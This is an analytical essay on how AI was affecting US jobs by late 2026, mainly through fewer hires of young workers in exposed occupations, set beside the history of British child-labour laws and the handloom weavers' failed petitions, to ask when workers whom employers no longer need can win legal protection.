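The United States in late 2026 is far from being an economy that needs few workers. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.1 per cent in October and under 5 per cent since September 2021. The November jobs report put it at 4.0 per cent. But hiring is weak. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected them to grow by 90,000.

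Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. The bank Goldman Sachs separately counts layoffs that companies attribute to AI, and has modelled AI's overall effect on employment.

| Measure | Period | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger: announced cuts that employers blamed on AI | January to November 2026 | 142,393 |
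| Challenger: the same, since it began tracking AI | 2023 to November 2026 | 214,218 |
| Goldman Sachs: announced layoffs that companies blamed on AI | May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 |
| Goldman Sachs: modelled net loss in industries affected by AI | As of June 2026 | About 11,000 a month |

The two counts of announcements differ mostly because they cover different periods. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives Challenger's total for the longer period and a figure of 20,992 for November alone. Without November, Challenger's total is 193,226, and Goldman's is only about 8 per cent higher.

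The modelled loss estimates how much lower employment is than it would be without AI, so it includes people whom companies never hired. Lichtenberg points out that the counts of announcements miss hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

Neither count is large compared with the American workforce. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in eleven months, less than one in a thousand of the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs. Cuts blamed on AI were 2.6 times as high as a year earlier, although Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, shows that announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41 per cent to 692,510. Most layoffs never appear on such a list. In recent years American employers have laid off or discharged more than 1.5 million people in a typical month.

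The monthly figures also vary far more than the technology does. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May and 1,265 in October, before the rise to 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can produce such swings. An announcement may also cover jobs that will not be cut for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

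Employers' explanations are better evidence that AI has become an acceptable reason for cutting staff than that AI is doing the work. An executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors about automation. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. A company that dismisses programmers to pay for a data centre can truthfully cite AI, even if the programmers' work has not been automated. But New York's official layoff notices have not mentioned AI at all, so employers may exaggerate its role in one setting and conceal it in another.

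AI also creates work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its usual trend since 2022. This is larger than either count of layoffs, but it does not make up for the jobs lost, because a customer-service agent in Ohio cannot easily become an electrician in Louisiana, and construction jobs end when the building is finished.

### The missing hires

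Payroll records don't depend on employers' explanations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The data covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how far language models could do or assist with the tasks, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

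They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no similar gap.

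Firms created most of this gap by hiring fewer young people, without dismissing more. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with their work. Base pay has hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, although the more exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and it is wider in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms, both of which support AI as a cause. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute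 for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts ended too, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. A firm can keep the same headcount for some time if it hires fewer people and fewer people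 leave.

### What AI agents finish on their own

AI companies are likely to be among the first to replace their own staff, because they have the best models and understand them well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those involving writing the code that serves models to users.

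An agent that succeeds at 46 per cent of tasks saves less than 46 per cent of the work, because someone has to check all its results. Suppose a researcher would take three hours to do each of a hundred tasks, or 300 hours in total, and needs half an hour to give each task to an agent and check the result. Delegating and checking takes 50 hours, and redoing the 54 failed tasks takes another 162, so the researcher works 212 hours and saves 29 per cent. If the agent succeeded at 90 per cent of tasks, the researcher would work only 80 hours and save 73 per cent. The need for people can therefore fall quickly as agents improve.

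Computing power is also still expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI considers this worthwhile because it makes highly paid researchers more productive. Few employers would spend that much to replace a clerk, though many clerical tasks need far less computing, and prices are likely to fall.

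### Companies with very few employees

Companies with tiny staffs existed before today's AI. The messaging service WhatsApp had 55 employees and about 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014. But Facebook's regulatory filings show that WhatsApp's revenue in 2013 was only $10.2 million, or about $185,000 per employee, which many ordinary firms exceed. The chip designer Nvidia, which had about 36,000 employees, reported revenue of $130.5 billion for the year to January 2025, or roughly $3.6 million per employee.

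A company with high revenue per employee may still rely on many people it does not employ. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips and pays other companies, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. Suppose a software company has five employees and sales of $10 million, or $2 million per employee. If it pays $6 million for cloud computing and $3 million to freelancers and outside firms, only $1 million is left, or $200,000 per employee. Dozens of people outside the company may be working for it.

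A business can have no employees without being automated. The US Census Bureau counted nearly 30 million businesses without paid staff in 2022, far more than the number with employees. Most belong to self-employed people, such as hairdressers, drivers and consultants, who do the work themselves. Together, businesses without paid staff account for less than 4 per cent of all business sales.

A new company that ran on AI would be hard to find in the available data. The ADP sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees, and the main results come from firms that have existed since at least January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they warn that ADP's clients may not fully represent new businesses. If start-ups with almost no staff were taking customers from older firms, the effect would appear in payroll data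 only once the older firms began to shrink.

### Where businesses stand in late 2026

On this evidence, the present matches the mildest of the three cases. Some businesses need fewer workers than before, mainly for junior jobs in occupations that AI can partly automate. Companies that need almost nobody may exist, but they employ and displace too few people to affect national figures. Human work has not lost its value across the economy, so the view that businesses will go on needing people is right about the present.

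This view is less secure as a forecast. Only a quarter of American workplaces used AI in Goldman's latest survey figures, so most have yet to find out how many people they can do without. Cameron, in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports that Goldman economists expect slow hiring and few layoffs through 2027, and a larger effect from AI in later years. They also estimate that AI could displace one worker in eleven. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until recessions, so a calm labour market may be a poor guide to the next downturn.

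Employers are adjusting by hiring less, which matters for labour reform because rules on notice, severance and unfair dismissal protect people who already have jobs. A graduate whom no firm hires cannot challenge a dismissal or rely on a union contract. Existing employees still have bargaining power, but they may use it to protect themselves rather than new recruits, as the west-coast dockworkers did in 1960.

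## Why the child-labour laws passed and whether they worked

Child-labour law is the best-documented test of what labour reform can do. It protected people who could not vote and had no unions, and economic historians have tried to measure what happened to them afterwards. Some find that machinery and rising incomes were already taking children out of the mills, while others find large numbers of children still working there decades after the first effective Act. They disagree partly because some count only those under thirteen as children and others count anyone under eighteen.

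### Nardinelli's case against the Acts

*Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli, 1980) made the best-known case that the laws mattered little. It compared counts of children under thirteen in textile mills, taken from parliamentary inquiries and factory inspectors' reports. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) restates its main figures. The number of these children fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, and their share of the mills' workforce fell from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent. By 1850 the share was 6.8 per cent.

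This looks like a success for the law, because the inspectors began enforcing the 1833 Act only after the 1835 count. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2005) reports that Nardinelli accepts that the Acts restricted young children's work in textiles, but thinks their effect on child labour as a whole was short-lived. He attributes the long decline to technology, which reduced employers' demand for children, and to rising incomes, which made parents less willing to send them to work.

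One such change was the move from water power to steam. In 1835 the proportion of children was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones. Nardinelli cautiously estimates that children made up 21 per cent of workers in water mills and 14 per cent in steam mills, so a complete switch to steam would have cut their share by a third without any law. He also points to the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that needed less human help.

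What happened after 1850 supports him. Tuttle gives S. J. Chapman's figures for cotton mills, where the share of workers under thirteen fell from 13.4 per cent in 1835 to 4.7 per cent in 1838 and was still 4.6 per cent in 1850. It then rose to 8.8 per cent in 1867 and 10.4 per cent in 1869, although the Acts remained in force. But the half-time system could have caused some of this rise, because a mill that wanted a child at a machine all day now had to employ two. An Act of 1874 also caused a brief rush of children into the mills that year, because it raised the minimum age from eight to ten but exempted those who had started work before 1875.

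Nardinelli finds that children's employment in textiles went on rising until compulsory schooling stopped it in the 1880s. Even on his account, a law helped to end child labour in the mills, though it was a schooling law that came half a century after the first inspectors.

### How child workers became the adult workforce

Galbi (1997), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills*, studies a fall in children's share of the workforce that had begun by 1835, before the 1833 Act took full effect. A survey of 143 water mills in 1788 found that children made up two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery. In 1835, 43 per cent of workers in 982 mills were under eighteen. The 1788 survey may have defined children differently, but the share also fell in towns where Galbi could use the same age limit throughout. Between 1816–19 and 1835, the share of cotton workers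 under eighteen fell from 47 to 39 per cent in Manchester, from 58 to 36 per cent in Stockport and from 65 to 47 per cent in Preston.

He argues that early mills hired children because few adults were used to factory work. Someone who had grown up on a farm had to learn to arrive on time, keep pace with a machine and accept close supervision. By the 1830s, many of the first child workers had grown up, and owners could hire adults who already knew the work. In 1833 a government inquiry asked 194 cotton-mill managers to compare workers who had started "from infancy" with those who had started later. Of those who gave a view, 84 per cent preferred people who had started young. In a sample from Manchester and Stockport in 1818–19, 78 per cent of workers had entered a factory before they were fourteen.

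To test this, Galbi compared 63 English towns in 1838, covering 1,353 cotton mills and about 187,500 workers. He estimated how the numbers of men, women and children under sixteen varied with the total horsepower of a town's mills, allowing for steam power, the local population and other factory jobs. His main estimates imply that mills in a town with twice the horsepower of another employed 114 per cent more men but only 85 per cent more children, or about 13 per cent fewer children for each man. This fits his explanation, since a town with more mills would have more adults who had worked in them as children. He found little sign that steam power made a difference, which weakens one of Nardinelli's reasons.

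Between 1818–19 and 1838, the number of children per man fell by 45 per cent in Manchester and 58 per cent in Stockport, but Galbi's estimates predict falls of only 18 and 29 per cent. Inspectors had been enforcing the Act for about three years by 1838, so enforcement may explain some of the difference. Galbi says the law cannot explain most of the decline before 1835 but may have been important afterwards. Doepke and Zilibotti cite him for a fall after the restrictions of the 1830s, but his paper is mainly about the fall before them.

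### Two mills and the 1851 census

The researchers You and Tertzakian doubt that children's factory work declined so early. From 1844 the law made mills keep a surgeon's certificate of age and a school attendance record for every child aged eight to twelve. These records survive for Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire. The two researchers took the names of children working there in the week of the 1851 census and looked them up in the census returns.

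The Strutt mills employed 174 such children, of whom 153 have been traced in the census. It recorded a job in cotton for 96 of them and listed nearly all the others only as "scholar". At Quarry Bank, 31 of 34 children have been traced, and the census recorded a job for 20. Across both places, it recorded no job for 68 of the 184 working children traced, or 37 per cent.

Carelessness by census takers is unlikely to explain the missing jobs, because none of those who recorded many of these children left out every child's job. The omissions followed birth order. In the Booth family, the census gave factory jobs to Lydia, fifteen, and Charles, fourteen, but listed Eliza, twelve, and Mary, nine, as scholars, although both worked in the mill. You and Tertzakian suggest that parents thought less of a younger child's small wage, or wanted to hide that the child had started work under age.

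They then raised the census figures by half to allow for the missing children, which gave just under 30,000 children aged eight to twelve working in cotton in England and Wales. As a check, they applied the ratio of children to men in Quarry Bank's wage books, about one to 4.5, to the number of men in the industry and got about 34,000. For all textiles, the corrected total is at least 58,000, slightly more than the 56,000 Nardinelli reports for 1835. They conclude that neither new technology nor the early Acts quickly reduced children's factory work.

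New machines often moved children to other jobs rather than putting them out of work. By 1851 Quarry Bank had no children in the rooms with its most mature spinning machines, where threads now broke less often. All 36 children in its wage books worked in winding, carding or mule spinning, where there was still plenty of work for them.

These are the best records of individual child workers, but they do not overturn the earlier studies:

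- The comparison with 1835 is rough. The census counted children who did textile work at home, whom factory inspectors did not count. The mills had also taken on many more adults by 1851, so the same number of children was a smaller share of the workforce.
- The Strutt figures are less steady than You and Tertzakian's conclusion suggests. Children made up 22 per cent of the workforce in March 1841 and 11.5 per cent in March 1844, a fall from about 258 children to about 122.
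- Both businesses were unusually large and technically advanced. You and Tertzakian think that such mills could best afford the schooling and shift arrangements that the law required for children, so smaller mills may have given children up sooner.
- The records begin in 1838, so they cannot test Galbi's finding about the years before.

The number of children employed also doesn't show how the law changed their hours. Under the Act of 1825, a child in a cotton mill could work 69 hours a week. After 1844, a half-timer who worked six and a half hours a day, six days a week, worked 39. A mill that employed a hundred children in both periods would have used little more than half as many hours of child labour in the second, and the children would have spent three hours a day at school. The attendance registers that You and Tertzakian used are evidence that some large mills complied.

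The three studies are therefore largely compatible. Young people's share of mill work fell before any effective law, because adults with factory experience became easier to hire. Enforcement after 1835 then cut the hours of the youngest workers and, at least for a time, their numbers, but mills that could adapt continued to employ them for decades.

### What inspection and prosecution achieved

The Acts of 1802 and 1819 left enforcement to local magistrates and achieved little. The four inspectors appointed under the 1833 Act did better, though not everywhere. In an early report, reproduced on The Peel Web, the inspector Leonard Horner wrote that most mills observed the main rules fairly well and that he had to prosecute many of the others. The historian A. E. Peacock, whom Doepke and Zilibotti cite, found that courts convicted many firms from 1834 onwards. Bartrip's *Success or failure?*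 (1985) replied to Peacock, and historians still disagree about how much those convictions achieved.

Penalties were often light. A page of cases from The National Archives includes that of William Kirk of Burnley, who employed two young people without a surgeon's certificate. He paid a £3 fine and £1 in costs, and the inspector dropped a second summons because trade was bad. A mill owner near Abergavenny who kept two children and two young people at work after two o'clock on a Saturday paid only costs, of £1 14s.

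Nardinelli argues that such fines were too small and too rare to deter many owners. Suppose an owner saved two shillings a week, or just over £5 a year, by employing a child under age instead of an older worker. If magistrates convicted one such owner in ten each year and fined him £3, breaking the law would cost an average of six shillings a year and still leave an owner almost £5 better off. Parents also had a reason to cheat, and inspectors worried about how many overstated a child's age.

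By the end of the century, inspectors rarely lost in court. Magistrates dismissed only 75 of 3,220 cases under the Factory Acts in 1894, or about 2 per cent, according to figures given to Parliament in 1895 (Hansard). The low dismissal rate shows that inspectors brought cases they could prove, but it is little evidence of how many offences they missed.

Inspectors also helped to change the law. Bartrip (1982), in *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875*, notes that historians who disagree about much else accept that inspectors played a leading part in reform. Inspectors saw how owners evaded the rules and could tell Parliament which powers inspectors lacked. By 1840, according to *Factory reform in 1840s* (2011), inspectors too wanted further reform, and the Act of 1844 followed. In the best-regulated trades, unions later helped to enforce the law. According to the preface to Hutchins and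 Harrison, inspectors and joint officials of the union and the employers guarded standards in cotton spinning so well that no single owner could do much to lower them.

Compulsory schooling made the age limits easier to enforce, because teachers could notice an absence the same day, while an inspector might visit a mill a few times a year. Doepke and Zilibotti report that the authorities prosecuted nearly 100,000 truancy cases a year in the 1880s, more than for any offence except drunkenness. They also cite Robert Margo and Aldrich Finegan, who used the 1900 American census and found that school attendance rose significantly in states that combined compulsory schooling with child-labour laws, but not in states with schooling laws alone.

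### Adults who competed with children

Doepke and Zilibotti explain that unskilled adults might want a ban on child labour because children compete with them for work and hold down their wages. But many of these adults are also parents who need their children's pay. Their support depends on whether a ban would raise their own wages by more than their children earn.

Suppose an unskilled adult earns 100 a week and each child earns 10, roughly the proportion in Doepke and Zilibotti's model. Suppose also that a ban on child labour would make adult workers scarcer and raise their wage to 115.

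| Children at work | Family income before the ban | Family income after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 130 | 115 |
| One | 110 | 115 |
| None | 100 | 115 |

The family with three working children opposes the ban on child labour, and the other two families support it. In the full model, parents also weigh the cost of school against what an educated child will earn later. Skilled adults oppose a ban because unskilled labour makes their own work more productive.

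A country can get stuck with or without a ban on child labour because parents cannot change the number of children they already have. Where child labour is legal, poor couples have many children, come to depend on their wages and resist a ban. Where it is illegal, they have fewer children, send them to school and want to keep the ban. Doepke and Zilibotti argue that rising wages for skilled workers can move a country from allowing child labour to banning it. Young couples then choose smaller families and more schooling, until those who would gain from a ban outnumber those who would lose.

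Several facts fit this account. In Britain, skilled workers' pay rose relative to unskilled workers' in the early nineteenth century, though historians dispute by how much, and family size began to fall before the first major Acts. Eight American states set a minimum working age of fourteen before 1900, and their average birth rate fell from 30 per thousand in 1860 to 25 in 1890. In fourteen states that waited until after 1910, it rose from 29 to 30. These are only correlations, and richer, more urban places might have had both smaller families and stricter laws.

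There is also direct evidence that adult workers wanted to limit competition. In 1829 John Doherty, secretary of the Manchester mule-spinners, proposed that only the sons and brothers of spinners should learn to spin. Galbi reports this as a response to the number of child workers who would later compete for adult jobs. But working people were divided over child labour, as one would expect from the argument of Doepke and Zilibotti, who quote the historian Hugh Cunningham. He found that the most persistent defenders of child labour in Lancashire were themselves working-class, to the embarrassment of union leaders.

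The theory fits the later laws better than the Act of 1833. In the model, a ban passes when most adults want it, but few workers could vote in 1833. Doepke and Zilibotti reply that unions also won reforms through strikes and public campaigns. They accept that humanitarian groups were a major force behind the first laws and that unions became the main supporters only in the second half of the century.

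Doepke and Zilibotti's model also suggests why studies might underestimate the laws' effect. In it, families begin to send fewer children to work before a ban passes, and this creates the majority for the ban. A researcher who compares the trend just before the ban with the trend just after may see little change and conclude that the law did nothing. In their simulation, the share of children working would have levelled out at 80 per cent without a ban, so the ban accounts for four-fifths of the total fall. This figure depends on the numbers they put into the model and is not an estimate for Britain.

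### Why owners might want schools

Galor and Moav (2006) argue in *Das Human-Kapital* that factory owners had their own reason to support reform. Early machines needed little skill, and in 1841 fewer than 5 per cent of working men had jobs that strictly required them to read. As owners installed more and better machines, they earned more from each one if the worker using it was educated. Poor parents could not borrow to pay for school, and no owner wanted to educate workers who might then leave for a rival. James Kitson, an ironmaster in Leeds, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that manufacturers who set up schools would be doing it so that "others may reap the benefit". Owners therefore had an interest in tax-funded schools, even if they bore much of the cost.

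Galor and Moav tested this on the Education Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. In the final vote, 221 members of Parliament supported the bill, 115 opposed it and 226 abstained. Galor and Moav expected more support from members whose counties had more people in skilled industrial work. They analysed 455 Liberal and Conservative members using an ordered probit, a statistical model that estimates how each factor moves a member along the scale from opposing to abstaining to supporting.

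Galor and Moav found the link they expected. It remained strong when they allowed for average income, differences between England, Scotland and Wales, and the share of Nonconformists (Protestants outside the Church of England, who disliked the role the bill gave that Church). But most MPs voted along party lines. Only three Conservatives opposed the bill and only 19 Liberals supported it. Once Galor and Moav allowed for party, the estimated effect of skilled work fell by more than a third and was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard.

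They reply that skilled industry also influenced which party a county elected, so controlling for party hides part of skilled industry's effect. Their results do link skilled counties with Conservative members, though a footnote wrongly gives the party as Liberal. A bigger problem is that their "skill-intensive" jobs include shops, banking, insurance and the professions as well as engineering, so the measure may reflect middle-class voters who wanted secondary schools for their own children. The vote also took place almost seventy years after the Act of 1833 and was not about child labour.

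The test therefore modestly supports the claim that owners wanted schools, but doesn't support the claim that they wanted child-labour laws. Doepke and Zilibotti found little historical evidence that owners campaigned for such laws. In their model, a ban at first costs owners money because they lose cheap workers, and they gain later only if the demand for skill rises enough. Doepke and Zilibotti think it more likely that owners who needed skilled workers resisted the laws less.

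### Campaigners, landowners and large mills

Some people opposed child labour without any obvious gain to themselves. According to The Peel Web's *The Factory Question*, Lancashire magistrates resolved in 1794 not to let masters take on pauper children and work them for long hours. In 1832 Michael Sadler, a member of Parliament, led an inquiry that shocked the public with workers' accounts of cruelty. Its evidence was one-sided. Nardinelli notes that campaigners had selected and coached the witnesses, and that even Friedrich Engels, a fierce critic of the factories, thought the report biased. But the following year a royal commission also found a case for protecting children, and the government based the 1833 Act on its report.

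Campaigning was not always enough to change the law. Lord Ashley, who led the ten-hours movement in Parliament, failed to add a ten-hour limit to bills in 1838, 1839 and 1841. Parliament was willing to protect children but resisted a limit that would also have shortened the day for adults. The limit passed only in 1847, when John Fielden, a mill owner, took the Ten Hours Bill through the Commons while Ashley was out of Parliament.

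Landowners may have welcomed a law that hurt mill owners, their rivals in the dispute over taxes on imported grain. Doepke and Zilibotti suggest that the two groups also had different interests in child labour, since farms used children while new machines needed skilled adults. On that reasoning, landowners would have opposed a general ban, but the early Acts did not apply to farms, so landowners could vote to restrict the mills and still employ children themselves. The motive is plausible, but Doepke and Zilibotti offer it as theory and have no evidence of how landowners voted.

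Large mills may have supported regulation because it hurt smaller ones more. If a school for half-timers cost £50 a year, a mill with a hundred children would pay ten shillings per child, while a mill with ten would pay £5 per child. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 Act favoured large steam-powered mills over water-powered rivals, which used more children. The Peel Web adds that manufacturers came up with the idea of government inspectors. An owner who obeyed the law had good reason to want inspectors to check competitors who did not.

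The evidence that mill owners wanted to burden their rivals is mixed. The two large businesses that You and Tertzakian studied did cope well with the law, but both had grown using water power, and Galbi found little difference between steam and water mills once he allowed for other factors. He also points out that child labour was declining for other reasons, so owners would have gained less each year from burdening their rivals.

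### Protection without bargaining power

Children had almost no bargaining power in any of these accounts. Mills depended on them, but a nine-year-old could not organise a strike, and a parish apprentice could not even leave. Yet Parliament protected children before it protected adult men, who had far more bargaining power. This counts against the simplest form of the view that reform depended on owners needing workers, which holds that people win protection by threatening to withhold their own labour.

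A defender of that view can answer that other people used their power on the children's behalf. Adult spinners could stop a mill, and some of them stood to gain if children worked less. Owners needed healthy children to become the next generation of workers. The children's case shows that people without power can be protected if powerful people gain from the law, or at least lose little by it. But the mills still needed workers, so the case does not show whether Parliament would have protected people whom no employer wanted.

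### When the cheaper substitute is a machine

A child-labour law also restricts a cheaper substitute for adult workers. AI agents may undercut clerks as children undercut older mill workers, which raises the question of who would support a law restricting the agents. Doepke and Zilibotti write only about children, so applying their reasoning to machines is an inference that their evidence does not test.

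In their model, the people who support a ban compete with the substitute for their labour and do not depend on the income it earns. Suppose a clerk earns 100 a day, and a tax on AI agents would raise that wage to 115 but wipe out whatever the clerk's household gains from AI through shares, a pension fund and lower prices. If the household gains 5 a day from AI, its income would rise from 105 to 115, so it would support the tax. If it gains 30, its income would fall from 130 to 115, so it would oppose the tax, just as the parents of three working children opposed the ban. People whose work AI makes more valuable, such as electricians who build data centres, would also oppose the tax.

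If this is right, the order of reforms matters. If a government first paid every citizen a large dividend from AI companies, voters would have a reason to oppose later limits on AI, because their income would depend on those companies. If it restricted AI first, more households would still live on wages and have a reason to keep the restrictions. In both cases people would come to defend the system they had planned their lives around, as parents do in Doepke and Zilibotti's model.

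The comparison between child labour and AI fails in three ways. A child who leaves the mill for school may return as a more skilled worker, so owners can eventually gain from a ban. Keeping an AI agent out of work does not make it more valuable later, so owners have less reason to accept one. The price gap between the banned labour and its replacement may also be much wider with AI. If a machine costs 5 a day and a worker 100, every job that the law protects costs somebody an extra 95 a day, and companies will try hard to avoid that. Finally, campaigners could describe the suffering of the children themselves, whereas campaigners against machines have to win sympathy for the adults who are replaced. Parliament restricted child labour but not the power looms that were ruining the handloom weavers.

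### Conditions under which reform succeeded

- The state employed its own inspectors. The evidence is strong that laws without them failed, since magistrates achieved little under the Acts of 1802 and 1819. It is weaker on how far the inspectors reduced child labour, because fines were low and historians dispute the effect of prosecutions.
- Compulsory schooling backed up the age limits. The evidence is fairly strong, with similar findings from Britain in the 1880s and the United States in 1900.
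- Employers could manage without the people whom the law restricted. The evidence is fairly strong for the years before 1835, when adults with factory experience became easier to hire. For the following decades it is mixed, because some advanced mills went on using many children.
- Campaigners and official inquiries made the harm public. The evidence is moderate. The Act of 1833 followed two inquiries, but Ashley's defeats show that publicity was not enough by itself.
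- Organised adults stood to gain. The evidence is moderate for the later laws, which unions supported, and weak for 1833.
- Families could afford to lose the children's wages. The evidence is moderate but rests on correlations between smaller families and stricter laws.
- Some owners gained from reform or lost little by it. The evidence is weak to moderate. Large mills coped better with regulation, but the best statistical test concerns schools and loses much of its strength once party is taken into account.
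- Landowners wanted to weaken the mill owners. The evidence is weak, because this remains a theory about motives.

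## Whether people whom employers do not need can still win protection

Mill children won legal protection while owners still wanted their labour. Britain's handloom weavers are a closer match for the workers AI may replace. They were adults with their own trade, which factories took over within a generation, and they repeatedly petitioned Parliament for help.

### How the weavers lost their wages

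In the 1770s and 1780s, spinning machines made cotton yarn so cheap that merchants needed many more people to weave it into cloth. Most weavers worked at home, chose their own hours and earned a set price for each piece. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that weavers earned about as much as building labourers in 1768, but more than them for roughly twenty years from the late 1790s.

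Allen argues that these high wages led to the power loom. The shuttle on William Horrocks's 1803 loom crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good weaver's crossed 65 times. The loom could still compete because mills ran it for twelve to fourteen hours a day and paid women less to work it than handloom weavers earned. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, inventors would have had to build a much better loom before anyone could profit from it. By the same reasoning, workers who win high pay today give AI companies more reason to automate their jobs first.

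Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, explain why a machine that raises output can lower pay. Suppose ten people with power looms make as much cloth as a hundred weavers did. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but a handloom weaver's pay depends on how much a merchant gains by hiring one more weaver, and a merchant who can buy the cheaper cloth gains little. Workers can still gain if the machine creates enough work elsewhere. Displaced spinners found such work in weaving. When weaving was mechanised, spinning already used machines, and no other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to take the weavers.

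According to Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, a handloom weaver's average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while cotton factory workers' pay stayed near 120. Yet the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000.

The power loom cannot explain most of this early fall. Britain had only 14,150 power looms in 1820. John Maxwell, an MP who took up the weavers' cause, reckoned in 1834 that each did the work of three weavers. Even if that was already true in 1820, the looms would have replaced only about 42,000 weavers in a trade of 240,000. Handlooms were cheap and the work was easy to learn, so people kept joining the trade, and the cheaper competition weavers faced before 1820 usually came from other weavers. The power loom better explains why wages never recovered. Weavers' weekly earnings were down to 75 pence in 1830, and by 1833 Britain had at least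 100,000 power looms.

### Thirty years of petitions

In 1808 George Rose asked the Commons for a bill to set a minimum price for weaving cotton. He said employers as well as weavers wanted it, but admitted he did not believe in the principle himself. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that most speakers opposed him. They predicted that a minimum would attract more people to an overcrowded trade and lead employers to keep only their best workers. Sir Robert Peel, who had introduced the Factory Act of 1802, was among the opponents. Rose withdrew the proposal. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, Parliament had been much more sympathetic to a minimum-wage bill in 1795.

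Weavers in Manchester, Bolton and the west of Scotland petitioned Parliament again in 1811, and it rejected both wage regulation and public money for them. According to Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, the committee that considered their requests held that regulating wages would violate each person's liberty to sell their labour on their own terms. It opposed giving the weavers public money even more firmly, which it said would raise expectations "unbounded in extent".

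By 1827 officials were treating the weavers as surplus. *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*, from the Select Committee on Emigration, described the move to power looms as gradual but certain, and the committee's task was to consider helping people emigrate.

Maxwell asked for a new inquiry in 1834. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that many weavers had "no direct representation". He also complained that weavers paid taxes on their food and other necessities while little of this tax fell on power looms, which gave employers a reason to prefer the machine. Payroll contributions also give employers a reason to prefer machines today.

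The inquiry went ahead and recommended local boards to regulate the price of weaving. Hansard's *Hand Loom Weavers* records the 1835 debate on the resulting bill. Maxwell described a weaver who had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 and now earned five shillings and sixpence, though he worked two hours longer each day. Maxwell said such people could not easily change trades because other workers' unions kept them out to protect their members' wages.

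Charles Poulett Thomson, the trade minister, replied that Parliament would eventually have to fix every wage in the country. Joseph Hume said a law might make employers pay a shilling more but could not make customers pay it. John Bowring thought the bill would give mill owners another reason to install power looms.

The House voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce the bill. Bowring, who had many weavers in his constituency, said he would not vote, out of respect for their wishes. But the official list shows that he was paired with a supporter of the bill, meaning that two members on opposite sides agreed not to vote. A royal commission then investigated the weavers' condition from 1837 to 1841 and also rejected wage regulation.

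### Were the weavers unneeded or unrepresented?

Hume and Bowring had a good economic argument, because power looms were becoming cheaper than handwork for more kinds of cloth each year. But there were other ways to help the weavers. According to Bowring, some committee members wanted to tax machinery until handwork could compete with it. Another member, William Gillon, pointed out that Parliament had just voted £20 million to compensate slave owners for the end of slavery in the colonies, and proposed the same for the weavers. Shared among the 800,000 people said to live by weaving, £20 million would have come to £25 each, or about 21 months' pay at five shillings and sixpence a week.

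| Group | Did employers need them? | Could they vote? | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton weavers, 1808 | Yes, handlooms made nearly all cotton cloth | Few could | Refused a minimum wage |
| Handloom weavers, 1835 | Less each year | Few could | Refused again |
| Children in textile mills, 1833 | Yes | No | Limited their hours |
| Slave owners, 1833 | Does not apply | Many could, and some sat in Parliament | Paid them £20 million |

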